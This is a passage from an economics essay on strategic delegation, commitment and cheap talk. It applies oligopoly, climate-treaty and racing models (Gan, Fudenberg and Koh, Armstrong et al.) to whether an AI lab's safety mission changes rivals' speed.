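A manager who shared her concern would almost close the firm, and firm 2 would replace half of the lost output. By her own standard, she would do better with a manager who cared only about profit, and slightly better still with one who cared a little about safety. If w were 30, her best instruction would be to maximize profit alone, but if it were 90 or more, she should shut the firm down.

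Anthropic's case for having safety-focused labs at the frontier resembles this argument, because it assumes that others would build powerful AI anyway, which means r is close to −1. Its hope for a "race to the top on safety" requires a positive r. Both can be true only if safety testing is a strategic complement and speed is a strategic substitute. A lab that wants to go fast for commercial reasons also has an incentive to say that its rivals would fill any gap it left.

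### Voters who choose delegates less green than themselves

Economists have studied the same problem in climate policy. A country's emissions help its own industry, while the damage falls on every country. Voters or governments take the role of the owner, and the politician or negotiator they choose takes the role of the manager.

*Strategic delegation in the formation of modest international environmental agreements* (Spycher and Winkler, 2022) assumes that each extra tonne of emissions does more harm when global emissions are already high. If one country cuts its emissions, a further tonne does less harm, so the others emit more. The paper's formulas imply that, with two countries acting separately, a country whose marginal benefit from emitting falls as steeply as its marginal damage rises will offset half of any cut by the other. If its leader cared twice as much about the damage, it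 would offset two-thirds, because a leader who cares more also responds more when the harm from a further tonne falls. A careful lab might likewise respond to a rival's caution by going faster.

Governments therefore have a reason to appoint delegates who care less about the environment than they do. Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2005), in *International Environmental Agreements and Strategic Voting*, find that when pollution affects the whole world equally, voters elect politicians who pay no attention to the environment, and the treaty those politicians negotiate achieves nothing. If governments could not negotiate, voters might elect greener politicians, suffer less damage and end up better off.

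Negotiation gives governments another reason to choose such a delegate. In *The Political Economy of Negotiating International Carbon Markets*, Arvaniti and Habla (2021) explain that a delegate whose country seems to have little to gain from a deal can get the other side to contribute more, so both sides send delegates who are less green than their governments. Emissions in their model still end up lower than they would be without cooperation, although one government may be worse off. The contrast with Buchholz and colleagues arises partly because each further cut in emissions costs more than the last in Arvaniti and Habla's model, which allows an equilibrium in which both delegates still care somewhat about the damage.

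In Hattori's *Strategic Voting for Noncooperative Environmental Policies in Open Economies* (2010), whether voters choose a greener delegate depends on which policy the delegate controls. When firms compete on price, voters prefer politicians greener than themselves to set pollution taxes. They prefer less green politicians to set emission standards. Arvaniti and Habla summarise his general result: voters choose greener delegates when policies are strategic complements and less green ones when policies are substitutes. This matches the formula for m.

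Whether a rival responds to restraint with more restraint or less can also depend on the size of the danger. *Endogenous Timing in Strategic Environmental Policymaking* (Hattori and Kitamura, 2011) finds that two countries' pollution taxes are substitutes when the damage is small and complements when it is large. If AI labs behaved the same way, one lab's restraint would work best when its rivals also faced serious harm.

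Spycher and Winkler identify another reason for countries in a weak agreement to appoint a greener delegate. Suppose members promise to count only half of the harm they do to one another. A government can make up for this by appointing a delegate who is twice as concerned, because the other members then count half of a larger number. An owner can thus gain from a very cautious delegate if rivals have agreed to take that delegate's concerns into account, but rivals acting alone may take advantage of the caution.

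### A prize for finishing first

Labs also compete to be first, which the climate models leave out. *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) is an early model of this race, in which each team can give up some safety to raise its chance of winning. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* recounts that it can be rational for every team to cut its safety investment, even though this creates a high risk of a calamity in which nobody wins. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger can grow when teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities.

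In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same industry resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which raises the risk of "doom". Above a critical number of firms, each firm keeps racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative value for it. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

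In their model, competitors should slow down if one company convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more cautiously, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work. This can leave all the companies better off. A government project that put safety before speed could have the same effect. In the mixed oligopoly, by contrast, private firms expanded when the state's firm held back.

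Labs can also have a reason to wait for one another. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that a firm may release a product prematurely to gain a first-mover advantage, but may also delay to learn from a rival's experience. If one lab committed to wait, a rival that had hoped to learn from its release might then have less reason to wait.

### Three labs, one of which slows down

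In economist Li Gan's model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), rivals may respond to one lab's restraint by slowing down or by speeding up. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable and keeps to that share throughout. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers.

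Slowing down gives a lab time to build up more safety knowledge before each new level of capability, but also exposes it for longer to the danger of the systems it already has. Gan adds up this danger over the period as a cumulative hazard H, which gives a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H). A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's future business. When three labs go at the same speed, each contributes a third of the hazard.

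Each lab maximises

(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for arriving late) × (B + Πp).

B is the value of the lab's business if it survives, Π is an extra prize for commercial leadership, and p is the lab's chance of winning that prize. In the main scenario, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 2.5.

If the three labs chose one speed together, they would accept another month of delay as long as it reduced the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%, the monthly rate at which they discount later earnings. A lab in the race requires a reduction of 8.3%. About 0.5 points of the difference arise because the lab bears only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, and the other 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

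When one lab slows down, each rival becomes more likely to win, and this affects the rival's incentives in two ways. With three labs, the contest becomes more like an even race between the other two, so extra speed buys more additional chance of winning. But each rival also expects more from surviving, so the same additional chance is a smaller proportion of what a catastrophe would destroy. Gan shows that, starting from equal speeds, rivals respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down if

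Π/B > N(N − 2),

where N is the number of labs. They speed up if Π/B is smaller. With two labs, any prize is large enough to make the rival slow down. With three labs, the prize must exceed three times B, and with four it must exceed eight times B. Restraint is therefore more likely to backfire in a crowded field.

In the three-lab scenario, Gan sets the prize at exactly three times B, so rivals do not respond to a very small step toward restraint but do slow down after a large one. When all three labs race, each puts 50% of its computing power into research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule binding all three to the single research share that maximises their joint payoff would cut that share to 0.06%, lengthen the takeoff period to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe to about 6%.

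The next table shows what happens if one lab commits to a lower research share and the other two adjust.

| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's share | Risk if one lab is restrained | Risk if all adopt that share | Part of the common rule's reduction achieved by one lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

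In the last row, one lab almost stops its capability research, and its two rivals each cut theirs from 50% to 35%. Gan's formulas imply that if the rivals had stayed at 50%, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%, so their response accounts for only about 4 points of the 18-point fall in risk. Measured by research shares, r is about +0.6, because the restrained lab cuts 50 points and its rivals cut 15 each. Measured by cumulative hazard, r is only about +0.2. The rivals' 30% cut in research delays their arrival by only about two months, partly because their computing power doubles every six months.

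The same formulas imply that the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in eighty. Its payoff drops by about a fifth, even after allowing for the better chance of survival, while each rival's payoff roughly doubles. An owner who also cared about people outside the company might accept that loss because the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25% to 43%, but a profit-seeking owner would not. Gan points out that a voluntary pledge to follow the coordinated speed would likewise fail, because every lab would gain by speeding up again.

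A safety mission may also lead a lab to do more safety research instead of slowing down. Gan finds that general improvements in safety research make labs race faster. If safety research became 25% more productive for every lab, the risk at the original speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But labs would speed up, raising their research share from 50% to about 61%, and the risk would be 66%. If every lab instead spent 25% of its computing power on safety, all of them would race as fast as the remaining computing power allowed, and the risk would be about 54%. The same reasoning applies to voluntary audits that do not limit speed, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026.

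Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The 75% risk and the 18-month takeoff come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that labs would race at a 50% research share and then chose the strength of the contest to produce that share. No strength produces it if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months or if the risk at full speed is below about 12%. In a milder version with a 25% risk, a common rule reduces it to about 4%, which leaves much less for any restraint to achieve.

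Gan also leaves revenue from customers during the takeoff period out of the labs' payoffs. The payoffs exclude losses to the rest of society too, so the common rule is best for the labs but not necessarily for the world. Each lab also keeps the same research share throughout, so it cannot respond when a rival pulls ahead. This last assumption matters most for a mission meant to change what rivals do.

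### When labs can watch one another and respond

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a full race. A safety threshold, which could represent progress in alignment research, rises at a steady rate slower than the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, and the risk can grow as that firm moves further beyond it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

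Firm 1's profit at any moment is

e^(αA₁ − βA₂),

where A₁ and A₂ are the two firms' capabilities. A firm gains from its own progress at rate α and loses from its rival's at the smaller rate β. If the threshold rises at speed g and a firm's top speed is 1, what happens depends on how the risk of racing compares with two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh measure that risk as the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to the firms as it actually is.

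| Risk of racing | If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below the lower cutoff | Below 0.5 | Firms race, and they cannot sustain permanent pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing are possible |
| Above the upper cutoff | Above 1 | Pacing is possible, and racing regardless of circumstances is not |

Below the lower cutoff, the firms gain more from the extra growth that racing brings than they lose from the danger, so they would race even if each could trust the other to slow down. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is so great that the leading firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

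Between the cutoffs, the value of restraint depends on what the rival will do later. In the example, with a risk of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two tied firms would each get a payoff of 0.40, relative to their starting profit, if both kept pace with the safety threshold, but only about 0.345 if both raced. A firm slightly in the lead would get about 0.340 if it waited for a rival that then raced anyway, compared with 0.345 if it raced from the start. A mission could help in this middle range by convincing a rival that the lab will stay at the safe pace once they are level, but if the rival will race regardless, restraint only gives up the lead.

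Even in the equilibrium with pacing, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. Its progress raises its own profit and adds nothing to the danger, which depends only on the more advanced firm. It also hurries because a leader is less willing to wait for a slow follower. If safety is too far behind, the leader loses too much by waiting and keeps racing.

The rule of 1 + r can therefore mislead when the danger comes from the frontier. A trailing lab that slows down reduces total speed but not the risk, and may even make the leader less willing to pause. The risk falls at once if the leader slows down, although the follower keeps racing and the leader gives up its advantage.

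In the model, pacing is easier to sustain when safety progress is faster, the danger is greater or firms are more patient. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about disaster only because it ends their profits. They note that if firms took any losses to society into account, pacing would be easier to sustain and firms would race in fewer circumstances. This is the clearest support for safety missions in the model, but it concerns firms in general and doesn't show how much one firm's mission would achieve if its rival cared only about profit.

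Pacing is harder to sustain when progress is hidden. Suppose a rival sees a firm's new capabilities only when the firm deploys them, after a fixed delay. A firm that secretly starts racing can then build a lead before the rival finds out. If the risk above the threshold is a constant 0.9 in the same example, pacing is still worth 0.40, but a secret race is worth about 0.41 if the rival learns of it after one unit of time, so the firm would cheat. Pacing holds only if the delay is shorter than about 0.6 units. Below the lower cutoff, no delay is short enough for pacing to hold, while at or above the upper cutoff, it can hold with any delay.

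Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities could make a race more dangerous. Each team in their model chooses its level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close can tempt a team to cut corners but cannot help it respond later. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond, so a firm has less to gain from racing if it expects its rival to notice. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress before deployment, for example by giving access to an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

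## Why the objective must be visible and hard to change

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing broke down when a firm could hide its progress for too long. Firms can hide or alter their goals too. The owner in the duopoly example earned an extra 112.50 by placing a weight of 1/3 on consumer surplus, but only because firm 2 could see the weight and expected it to last.

### Goals that rivals cannot see

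Suppose firm 1's owner sets the same weight but firm 2 doesn't know. Firm 2 expects an ordinary profit-seeker and makes 30 units. Firm 1's manager, who knows this, makes 42, and the firm earns 756 instead of 900. Since firm 2 does not cut its output, the owner does best by leaving profit as the goal. Merely saying she has set the weight would not help, for the same reason Row's announcement to Column failed.

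Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that a secret contract cannot work as a commitment if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, and if the owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Lambertini and Trombetta (1998), in *Delegation and Firms' Ability to Collude*, note that the outcome is then the same as if the owners had never hired agents.

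Katz adds that these conditions typically fail in practice. An owner may need to motivate her manager or share risk with him, and the terms that do this can also change how he competes. For example, if an owner cannot watch her salespeople at work, rivals can guess without seeing the contract that she pays commission and that her staff will push for volume. But raising the commission further would not influence rivals, because they would not see the increase.

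*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes cases in which hidden delegation benefits the player who delegates. The benefit depends on whether the agent receives incentives or instructions, whether the players may meet again, and how likely others are to observe the arrangement. Repetition plausibly helps because a rival that never sees the contract can still learn about it from the agent's behaviour over the years.

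The running example shows how much a chance of being seen is worth. Suppose firm 2 learns firm 1's true goal with probability p and otherwise has to guess. In equilibrium its guess is right, and firm 1's owner does best to choose a goal that leads to an output of

q₁ = 90/(3 − p).

| Chance that firm 2 sees the goal | Firm 1's output | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 900 |
| 10% | 31.0 | 915 |
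| 50% | 36 | 972 |
| 100% | 45 | 1,012.50 |

If Firm 2 has a 50% chance of seeing the owner's chosen objective, the owner gets almost two-thirds of the gain from full visibility. This is encouraging for a company that lets outsiders inspect it only occasionally, but the result depends on Firm 2 either learning the true objective or knowing that it has learned nothing.

### Goals that rivals see imperfectly

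Rivals more often have evidence that could be wrong, such as press reports or remarks by former staff. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, finds that even a slight chance of such error eliminates the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs in Bagwell's example, with the leader's payoff first in each cell. The option names here are illustrative.

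| | Follower yields | Follower holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader stays small** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two choose at the same time, the leader stays small, because staying small earns it 1 more than expanding, whatever the follower does. The follower therefore holds firm and each gets 4. If the follower can see the leader's choice perfectly, the leader expands, the follower yields and the leader gets 5.

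Now suppose the follower is certain that the leader will expand, and she gets a report of the leader's choice that is right 99% of the time. If the report shows that the leader stayed small, she will conclude that it is one of the rare mistakes and yield anyway. But a leader who knows she will yield regardless of the report can stay small and collect 6, so her certainty is unjustified. If each player settles on one course of action (a pure strategy), the only equilibrium is for the leader to stay small and the follower to ignore the report, and each gets 4.

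The same could happen to a lab with an excellent reputation for caution. If rivals were so sure of its mission that they dismissed every sign to the contrary, the lab could abandon the mission without changing their behaviour, and their certainty would then be mistaken.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. With a 99% accurate report, there is an equilibrium in which the leader expands 99% of the time. A report that the leader stayed small is then as likely to be true as false. The follower always yields when the report says that the leader expanded, and yields about 49% of the time when it says otherwise. That is just enough resistance to make the leader indifferent between expanding and staying small.

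The leader's expected payoff in this equilibrium is about 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. It falls to about 4.88 with 90% accuracy and 4.50 with 75%. Turocy calculates that this high-commitment equilibrium exists only if reports are right at least three-quarters of the time. Commitment loses value gradually as reports become less accurate, provided rivals retain a little doubt and sometimes act on bad news.

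Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend part of this defence to games with many leaders and followers. Unless the payoffs coincide in special ways, a game with a little noise has outcomes close to at least one outcome of the same game without noise.

But the game with 99% accuracy has three equilibria, and in the third the leader expands only 1% of the time. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of how players choose among equilibria, in which they choose the one that favours the leader. Schlag and Oechssler (2000) instead model players who learn over time, and find that these players often end up at the outcome without a first-mover advantage.

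An observation cost can undermine commitment as much as noise can. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that if a follower must pay even a small amount to observe the leader, payoffs in many standard games are the same as if she could not observe at all. A follower who is confident of what she would see has no reason to pay, so the leader expects no check and has no reason to keep to the plan. The paper finds that commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational. The leader's private information can also help, according to the survey of results in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011). A rival that doesn't know a firm's costs or convictions has more reason to take evidence about the firm's behaviour seriously.

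### What players did with noisy evidence

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. In a game like Bagwell's, a first mover was paid 4.80 German marks if he committed and the follower yielded, compared with 3.20 if he did not commit and the follower did not yield. In the noisy versions, the first mover hid his choice in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the follower received a true or a false report.

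Forty students played each of three versions for five rounds, never meeting the same opponent twice. Another 22 played ten rounds with the noisiest reports.

| Share of false reports | First movers who committed in the first round | First movers who committed in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

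Bagwell's prediction fitted only the inexperienced players who faced 10% noise. With practice, most first movers learned to commit, because followers treated the report as if it were the actual choice. Followers who received a report of commitment refused to yield in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%), compared with 10.4% of cases when they could see the choice perfectly. Huck and Müller suggest that some first movers in the version without noise stopped committing because they were bored.

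This is good evidence that a commitment can survive ordinary noise. But the students knew exactly how often reports were false, and first movers could not influence the reports about them. A company chooses much of what outsiders see and has reason to look faithful to its goals, so rivals should trust what they see less than the students trusted their reports. Huck and Müller also warn that when players have more than two options, the first mover may keep only part of the advantage.

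### Goals that the owner can change

A visible objective is of little use if the owner can replace it afterwards. Suppose firm 1 publishes the weight of 1/3 and firm 2 plans to make 22.5 units. Before production starts, firm 1's owner and manager secretly agree that the manager will maximise profit instead. He makes 33.75 units, and the firm earns about 1,139 instead of 1,012.50. The manager will agree if the owner gives him part of the extra 126.56. Economists call this renegotiation. If firm 2 foresees it, the published contract has no effect and both firms make 30 units.

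An owner who can wait even longer may do worse. If she can revise firm 1's goal after seeing firm 2's output, firm 2 can act as the leader and make 45 units, knowing that firm 1's best reply will be 22.5. Firm 1 then earns only 506.25.

Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, studies a firm that signs a contract with its workers to keep a newcomer out of its market. The contract commits the firm to high production, which would make entry unattractive. But if the newcomer enters anyway, the firm and its workers can both gain by agreeing to produce less. When the firm and its workers have the same information, they will renegotiate, so the contract does not deter entry.

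Private information can make the contract harder to renegotiate. Suppose only the firm knows how weak demand is. If the workers accepted cuts whenever the firm reported weak demand, the firm might report it too often. The workers may therefore refuse changes that would have benefited both sides, and production stays high. Such distrust is usually a drawback, but here it makes the contract more credible to the newcomer. Likewise, a board might refuse to relax a safety policy if it cannot check the chief executive's claim that rivals are about to overtake the company.

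*Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* finds a similar pattern in the debts of competing firms. If the parties to a contract share all their information, the possibility of renegotiation can destroy the contract's value as a commitment, but this generally doesn't happen if some party has private information. The paper contrasts contracts with capital investment, which the parties cannot undo by signing a new agreement.

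*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) goes further and assumes that owners can always renegotiate public contracts in secret, and that agents know things the owners do not. Whether a public contract still affects rivals then depends on the kind of competition, specifically whether the agents' actions are strategic complements and whether a rival's action directly helps or harms the owner. These two conditions correspond to r and b in the formula for a safety-minded owner's best penalty.

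### What can make a goal last

An owner can make a goal more durable by making it expensive to change. In the example, she is tempted to abandon a public goal that leads to output q₁ if the secret gain exceeds the cost of changing it. That gain is

(3q₁/4 − 22.5)².

The table shows the most profitable goal that firm 2 would believe at different costs of change.

| Cost of changing the goal | Firm 1's output | Firm 1's profit |
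|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 900 |
| 10 | 34.2 | 954 |
| 50 | 39.4 | 997 |
| 126.56 or more | 45 | 1,012.50 |

A cost of only 10 gives the owner almost half of the possible gain. Schelling's penalty of 1 could not offset a temptation of 2 because the player could only accept or refuse the tempting option. Here the owner can choose a more modest goal, which she would have less reason to abandon. A firm that could easily escape its commitments may therefore influence rivals more with a modest mission than with an ambitious one they don't believe.

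The owner can also give someone else a veto over changes to the objective. The best person to hold it is someone who would lose more from a change than the owner could gain, because the owner could not afford to buy that person's consent. A manager who cares only about his pay will accept any change that raises it. Someone who faithfully represented buyers would be reliable, because buyers would lose about 696 in consumer surplus if the firm secretly abandoned its goal, while the owner would gain only 126.56.

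Publicity helps if rivals learn of a change while they can still respond. If firm 2 hears that firm 1 has gone back to maximising profit, it raises its output to 30 and firm 1 earns 900. The owner would rather keep the goal and earn 1,012.50. Requiring public notice before any change takes effect could therefore protect the goal even if nobody could block the change. It would not help if rivals had already made irreversible decisions.

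Owners may also choose how long a contract lasts. Lambertini and Trombetta report an earlier finding that the best reply to a rival's long-term contract is another long-term contract when firms compete on quantity, but a short-term one when they compete on price. One firm's lasting goal can therefore encourage or discourage lasting goals at its rivals.

### Is a mission firmer than a pay contract?

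Albuquerque and Cabral believe a firm can show commitment more easily through a mission than through a manager's contract. Secret renegotiation can undermine the contract, whereas the mission rests on investors' known preferences and reputations. They give the example of Carl Icahn, an activist investor who bought a small stake in McDonald's in 2022 and nominated two directors to improve the treatment of pregnant pigs. Rivals who know an investor has such a preference have some reason to expect it to last.

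A company cannot secretly change a public mission statement. But rivals need to know how much weight the company gives its mission, and mission statements rarely include a number. Managers can lower that weight from, say, 1/3 to zero without changing the statement. A pay contract can specify the weight exactly, but outsiders may never see the contract.

Disclosure rules narrow this difference. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos quote the argument that many countries require listed companies to disclose what they pay their managers, which helps firms commit to the contracts. They also note Katz's concern that these disclosures reveal the payments but not the rules that produced them. A rival that learns a chief executive received $10 million cannot tell what he would have received if the firm had sold less.

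Investors' preferences are not permanent either, because investors can sell their shares. An investor with a small stake also needs the support of others. Albuquerque and Cabral acknowledge that outsiders cannot tell a shareholder who cares about a social goal from one who supports it only because it raises profit. Both act alike while the goal is profitable, but the second has reason to drop it once it is not. This weakens Albuquerque and Cabral's claim, because rivals most need to know what the company will do in that situation.

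One proposal is to have shareholders vote on mission statements, which would at least make changes slower and more public. Companies can also tie executive pay to the mission. Albuquerque and Cabral cite a finding that more than half of the companies in a Standard & Poor's sample tied part of executive pay to environmental, social or governance measures, though the weights were small, from about 1% to 12.5%. Rivals may learn more from a published weight of 5% than from a sweeping mission statement, as long as the measure is hard to manipulate.

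### When managers do not follow the goal

Even a visible and lasting goal can fail if the manager doesn't act on it. Strategic delegation models assume that managers do, but experiments give reason to doubt this. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Duopolies with Endogenous Incentive Contracts* (2008), players took the roles of owners and managers in two competing firms. The owners first chose whether to reward their managers for a mix of profit and revenue or for a mix of profit and performance relative to the rival. They then set the exact terms, and the managers chose how much to produce.

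The theory predicted that owners would choose relative-performance contracts, and they mostly did. But the managers' output did not respond to the contract's type or terms, and the strategic effect depends on that response. Relative-performance contracts made managers more aggressive only when the two firms had different types of contract. The paper suggests that fairness may explain part of the gap between the theory and the results, since a manager may resent an owner who keeps most of the profit, or dislike being paid to compete fiercely.

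The paper identified only one earlier experiment, by Huck and co-authors in 2004. It gave owners a narrower choice, letting them vary only the terms of a contract based on profit and revenue. Its results gave much less support to the prediction that owners would choose goals other than profit.

Laboratory managers play for small sums and have no careers to protect, so real managers may respond more strongly to their contracts. Still, the results suggest that rivals should look at what a company does as well as the goal it has set. If the company would have acted the same way without the goal, rivals have no reason to respond to the goal.

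### Three questions to ask of any commitment

Three questions help assess a charter, a pay contract or a published policy: who can see it, who can change it and who can enforce it. The answers need to cover both the wording of the goal and the weight the company gives it. The table applies these questions to four devices.

| Device | Who can see it | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
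| Secret pay contract | Owner and manager | Owner and manager together | Owner or manager |
| Published pay contract | Rivals too, if it gives the rule and not just the payment | Owner and manager together | Owner or manager |
| Mission statement | Everyone sees the words, but few see the weight | Usually the company's leaders | Often nobody outside the company |
| Published goal with a buyers' veto | Everyone | Owner, with the buyers' consent | Buyers, if they can detect a breach and act on it |

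The published pay contract shows why the second and third questions need separate answers. A court may be willing to enforce the contract, but neither party will sue if both prefer to ignore it. Rivals can rely on enforcement only if someone who wants the goal kept has the power to act.

That person must also be able to find out about a breach. Suppose firm 1 would pay a penalty of 500 if caught secretly abandoning its goal, but has a one-in-five chance of being caught. The expected penalty is 100, which is less than the 126.56 firm 1 would gain by abandoning the goal that leads to 45 units. Firm 2 should therefore not believe that firm 1 will keep that goal, though it could believe firm 1 would keep one that leads to about 43 units. If the chance of being caught rose to three in ten, the expected penalty would be 150 and the 45-unit goal would become credible.

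## When a mission statement is only talk

If outsiders cannot see how much weight a company gives its mission, and nobody can enforce it, rivals have only the company's word to go on. A costless message can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her ability when the employer does not. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people would hate it, Sally has no reason to lie, and the employer can learn her ability by asking. But if the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing from her answer.

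### How much a costless message can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests only partly match the listener's reveals only the range in which the truth lies.

Suppose a lab's true caution is a number from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely. Outsiders want to trust the lab as much as it deserves, while the lab wants to be trusted 10 points more than that. Outsiders therefore cannot believe an exact figure from the lab. If they took figures at face value, a lab at 50 would claim 60, and if they subtracted 10 points from every claim, it would claim 70.

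Two vague messages can work, however. Labs below 30 admit that they are not especially cautious, and outsiders give them 15 points of trust, the average for that group. Labs above 30 call themselves cautious and get 65. A lab at 20 would like 30 points of trust, but the only way it can exaggerate is to call itself cautious and get 65. Since 15 is closer to 30 than 65 is, it tells the truth.

The more a lab wants to exaggerate, the less it can convey. A lab that wanted 1 extra point of trust could have up to seven different messages that outsiders would believe. One that wanted 5 extra points could have at most three, and at 25 points or more, the lab's words would carry no information. In the example with two messages, outsiders who hear "we take safety seriously" can rule out the most careless labs but can't distinguish a lab at 35 from one at 95.

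Listeners can also ignore everything the speaker says. She then has no reason to choose her words carefully, so they are right to ignore her. Game theorists cannot rule out this outcome by logic alone. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd when the speaker has no reason to lie, because people start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?"

### "We will be careful" in two games

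A safety mission is also a message about what a lab intends to do. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to such messages. A message is self-committing if the speaker would have a reason to follow through once others believed it. It is self-signalling if only a speaker who intends to follow through would want others to believe it.

Suppose two labs each choose whether to be careful or to rush. Lab 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

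| | Lab 2 is careful | Lab 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab 1 is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab 1 rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and "we will be careful" fails both tests. If Lab 2 believed the message and was careful too, Lab 1 would earn 4 by rushing but only 3 by being careful. Whatever Lab 1 plans to do, it wants Lab 2 to be careful, so it would send the message either way. Even if Lab 2 knew the message was true, it would do better by rushing, so it should ignore the message.

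The game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a harder case in 1990. Farrell and Rabin tell it as a story about two hunters, but its payoffs can also describe labs for which rushing is less attractive.

| | Lab 2 is careful | Lab 2 rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab 1 is careful** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Lab 1 rushes** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Here the message is self-committing, because a lab that expects its rival to be careful earns 9 by being careful and 8 by rushing. But it isn't self-signalling. A lab that plans to rush would also promise to be careful, because it earns 8 if its rival is careful and 7 if its rival rushes. Aumann concluded that the promise conveys no information. Being careful is also risky enough that a lab should do it only if it is at least seven-eighths sure that its rival will too.

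Farrell and Rabin find this argument forceful but suspect that talk would still do much to help the players reach the better outcome. One reason is that a speaker who expects to be believed does best by keeping her word. Farrell had earlier suggested that Aumann's objection is compelling if the speaker chooses her action before she speaks, but less clear if she speaks first.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested these ideas on students in Barcelona, using games with the same structure. One player in each pair could send a written message before both chose.

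| Version of the experiment | Pairs that reached the best joint outcome |
|---|---|
| Aumann's game, no message | 16% |
| Aumann's game, message before the sender's choice | 86% |
| Aumann's game, message after the sender's choice | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before the sender's choice | 2% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate, but only 10% of all choices were cooperative. The students were willing to mislead one another when it paid, so honesty alone does not explain their success in Aumann's game. Talk helped less in an earlier experiment that Charness describes, in which both players sent messages at once. Players chose the cooperative option 42% of the time with messages and 19% without.

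The value of a lab's promise therefore depends heavily on which game the labs are playing. Fudenberg and Koh's model resembles Aumann's game in the middle range of danger, where firms may either race or keep to a safe pace. The timing effect is also discouraging for labs that publish a pledge after ordering the chips and setting the release date.

### What can turn talk into evidence

A message is better evidence if the sender has more to lose when it is false. *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) argues that a public pledge can meet this condition even if it has no legal force, because a chief executive who never meant to keep the pledge is more likely to break it and be publicly shamed.

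Suppose a pledge brings a company benefits worth 8, and being shamed for breaking it would do harm worth 20. A sincere company has a 10% chance of breaking the pledge, and an insincere one has a 60% chance. If outsiders notice every breach, the expected harm is 2 for the sincere company and 12 for the insincere one, so only the sincere company signs. If they notice one breach in four, the insincere company's expected harm falls to 3 and both sign. Labs may be closer to the second case, since breaches of a safety mission are hard to detect.

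Repeated dealings can also make a company protect its reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a lab that breaks a pattern of mutual care gains 1 immediately but loses 2 in every later round if its rival stops being careful. But if both labs know which round is the last, neither has reason to be careful in it. They then have no future care to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

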